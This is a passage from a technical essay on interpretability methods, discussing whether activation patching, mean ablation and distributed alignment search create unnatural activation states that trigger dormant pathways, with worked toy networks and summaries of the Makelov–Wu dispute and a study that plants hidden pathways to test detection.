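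Likelihood under natural inputs avoids both problems but is hard to estimate. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each component's activations and flags patched activations whose distance from the average is above 2, measured in units of the natural spread. Taken literally, this threshold would flag almost everything, because typical distances grow with the number of dimensions. An ordinary activation of 768 numbers would be about √768 ≈ 28 units from the average.

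The library labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference, and "harmless" otherwise. But we would also expect a large effect from an important component. And because the library scores each component separately, it can't detect an abnormal combination of normal values.

A third option is the distance to the nearest states that the model has produced. This can detect abnormal combinations if we measure the components together.

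### Two neurons on a circle

Suppose two neurons represent an angle θ, with h₁ = cos θ and h₂ = sin θ. The point (h₁, h₂) always lies on a circle of radius 1.

| Setting | h₁ | h₂ | Distance to the nearest natural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run, θ = 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Another prompt, θ = 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First neuron at its actual value, second patched from the other prompt | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
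| Both neurons at their means over all angles | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mean ablation sets both neurons to 0, a combination that no input produces, although each neuron is sometimes 0. Patching only the second neuron also moves the pair off the circle, even though the first keeps its actual value and the second gets a value from a real prompt.

If a later neuron computes C = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5), then C is 0 for every input, because h₁ + h₂ is never more than √2 ≈ 1.41 on the circle. After the patch, the sum is 2 and C is 0.5. This makes h₂ = 0 a but-for cause of C = 0 in the actual run under every version of the definition, even though no input could make C active. The normality condition would reject this witness if we count only points near the circle as normal.

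Mean ablation can't activate a neuron like C, because a weighted sum that is below a threshold at every natural state is also below it at their average. But with one more layer, mean ablation can have a similar effect. Four neurons can compute |h₁| + |h₂|, which is at least 1 everywhere on the circle. A fifth neuron that computes max(0, 1 − |h₁| − |h₂|) outputs 0 on every input, but it outputs 1 when h₁ and h₂ are both set to their means.

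Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching individual neurons will eventually produce an unnatural state unless the natural states form a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, each neuron's range doesn't depend on the values of the others.

### How far patched states lie from natural ones

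Grant and colleagues also measured this in trained models for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of prompts, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching learned directions. In each case, the altered states differed from natural states by more than natural states differed from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. The difference is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers, but they call it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

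In a small example, adding the average difference between classes A and B makes a network classify two class-B inputs as class A. For one input, the answer changes because of a unit that natural class-A inputs also activate. For the other, it changes only because of a unit that no natural input activates. Freezing that unit at its usual value of 0 removes the second change but not the first. Someone who checked only the answers would count both changes as successes.

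*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared its patched, noised and steered activations in the language model Gemma 3 with the clean ones. Their cosine similarity was above 0.99, and their lengths were between 0.91 and 1.10 times the clean lengths. Natural activations at the same positions typically had similarities of 0.997 to 1 and length ratios of 0.90 to 1.11. The length ratios are within the natural range, but a similarity just above 0.99 would fall below it.

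The study's comparison with the next token position is more persuasive. The interventions moved activations there by a similar amount but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption therefore can't explain the result, though a hidden pathway specific to the first position still could.

### The dispute over patching a direction

The best-known argument about hidden pathways concerns subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Researchers often find this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction that changes the answer as intended when patched.

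Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can succeed through a normally dormant pathway. Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x), Y = 2h₂ + h₃

Nothing reads h₁, and h₂ is always 0. Suppose we patch values from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1:

| What we patch | Hidden neurons | Y | Y with h₂ frozen at 0 |
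|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| The whole layer | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| The third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 1 |

The last patch works because h₁ differs between the two inputs and the chosen direction ties h₂ to h₁, so the patch also changes h₂, which affects the output but never varies naturally. Patching the third neuron also creates a state that no input produces, but this is harmless because h₁ doesn't affect the output. Requiring the patched state to be reachable would rule out both patches, while freezing h₂ at its actual value rules out only the one that relies on changing h₂.

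Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name comes first, both in an MLP that earlier work had considered unimportant for the task and in the residual stream:

| What the patch replaces | Decrease in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
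| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction in the row space, tested in the same way | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect disappears when they remove the part that the MLP's output weights map to zero, whereas the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. They conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual-stream direction is genuine.

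In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that these effects are "simply facts about how networks work". Natural activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good representation can also have a component in those directions. They apply the test to the small network's third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and find that only a fifth of the effect remains, with Y at 1.8 instead of 5.

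That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, Y is 5 again. Y is also 5 for the suspicious direction, because both directions leave the same vector after rescaling. So with rescaling, the test doesn't wrongly reject the third neuron, but it can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. They say that changing 4.2% of answers means the search found nothing, since the model gets over 90% right and DAS has reached about 85% on another task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit difference is a better measure, because several components often share a signal and three with this effect could together change the answer. The two groups agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed about 4%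 of answers with the MLP and 70% with the residual stream.

The deeper disagreement is about which variables to use. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the information and cancel each other. In the small network, we can replace h₁ and h₂ with

p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2, q = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, so Y = √2(p − q) + h₃

On natural inputs, p and q are equal, so they cancel. The suspicious patch sets p to its value from the other input while q and h₃ keep their actual values. Each value now occurs naturally, though the combination doesn't, so the modified definition allows this contingency. If the outcome is Y < 3, p is a cause. If the variables are neurons instead, the same patch sets h₂ to 2, a value it never takes on natural inputs.

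Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely in GPT-2, partly because DAS still finds such directions when the MLP's weights are replaced with random numbers. This seems a good reason not to treat the direction as something the model learned to use, although it doesn't show which variables are correct.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits the dispute by comparing each learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. A direction with a much larger effect than the whole state is suspect, but even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than the whole stream. The paper also points out that a patch along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two states, so it can activate a dormant pathway without an unusually large change.

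### Planting hidden pathways

To test whether distance can reveal the problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, but interventions can activate them. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify which successful interventions had depended on them.

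Distance from natural states at the patched position was a poor way to detect interventions that relied on a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", these interventions were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. The AUC for distance to the nearest natural state ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes alter the answer, while genuine successes often needed larger ones.

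A looser form of freezing worked better. The test measured how much of the model's preference disappeared when each intervention was rerun with every later MLP neuron confined to the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer. The AUC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. But in the three larger models it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when 128 neurons shared the pathway and each stayed within its own range, so that only their combination was unnatural. First moving each layer's activations towards nearby natural states helped in most of these cases.

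The results partly support both sides of the dispute. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on them. This confirms that searching for an effective direction can find the wrong mechanism. But in the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, and none did when the patch replaced the whole state.

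The one exception came when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B. About 30% of DAS's successes at choosing a verb form then relied on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because the true mechanism is unknown. The low rates elsewhere are weaker evidence than they look, because the same measure detected 80% to 94% of the planted cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination was unnatural.

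### Equations that hold for every state

One can also reject the premise that an intervention should produce a natural state. A network's equations are exact and apply to (1, 1) as well as to (1, 0), which is why Mueller describes networks as complete causal graphs. If a patch activates a dormant neuron, that is a fact about the network. By contrast, equations for a bridge that were estimated from ordinary traffic may be wrong under extreme loads.

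Halpern and Hitchcock can accept this, because normality in their account doesn't change what would happen under an intervention. It affects only which facts about interventions matter when we judge what caused an outcome. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) calls the causal model the "objective core" of causation and treats actual causation as a further, partly subjective relation.

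Whether an unnatural state is a problem therefore depends on the claim, as Grant and colleagues and Liu and Chen both argue. Someone who wants to control a model can use a dormant pathway if it works reliably. Makelov and colleagues accept this for editing facts stored in a model, since an edit is supposed to alter the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer had stored the fact. Likewise, a pathway that was dormant when the model answered "Mary" can't be part of how it produced that answer, even if activating it would produce "Mary" again.

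For claims about how an answer arose, normality seems more useful for grading witnesses than for excluding them. Halpern and Hitchcock already grade causes this way, by comparing the most normal witness for each. Mueller's view of zero ablation fits this approach, since he considers it generally unprincipled except for units whose default value is 0, such as sparse autoencoder features. A head has better support as a cause if removing it changes the answer in a nearly natural state than if the change requires a combination of frozen values that is far from natural. But applying this to a language model requires a measure of normality that detects unnatural combinations, and Liu and Chen found none that did so reliably.
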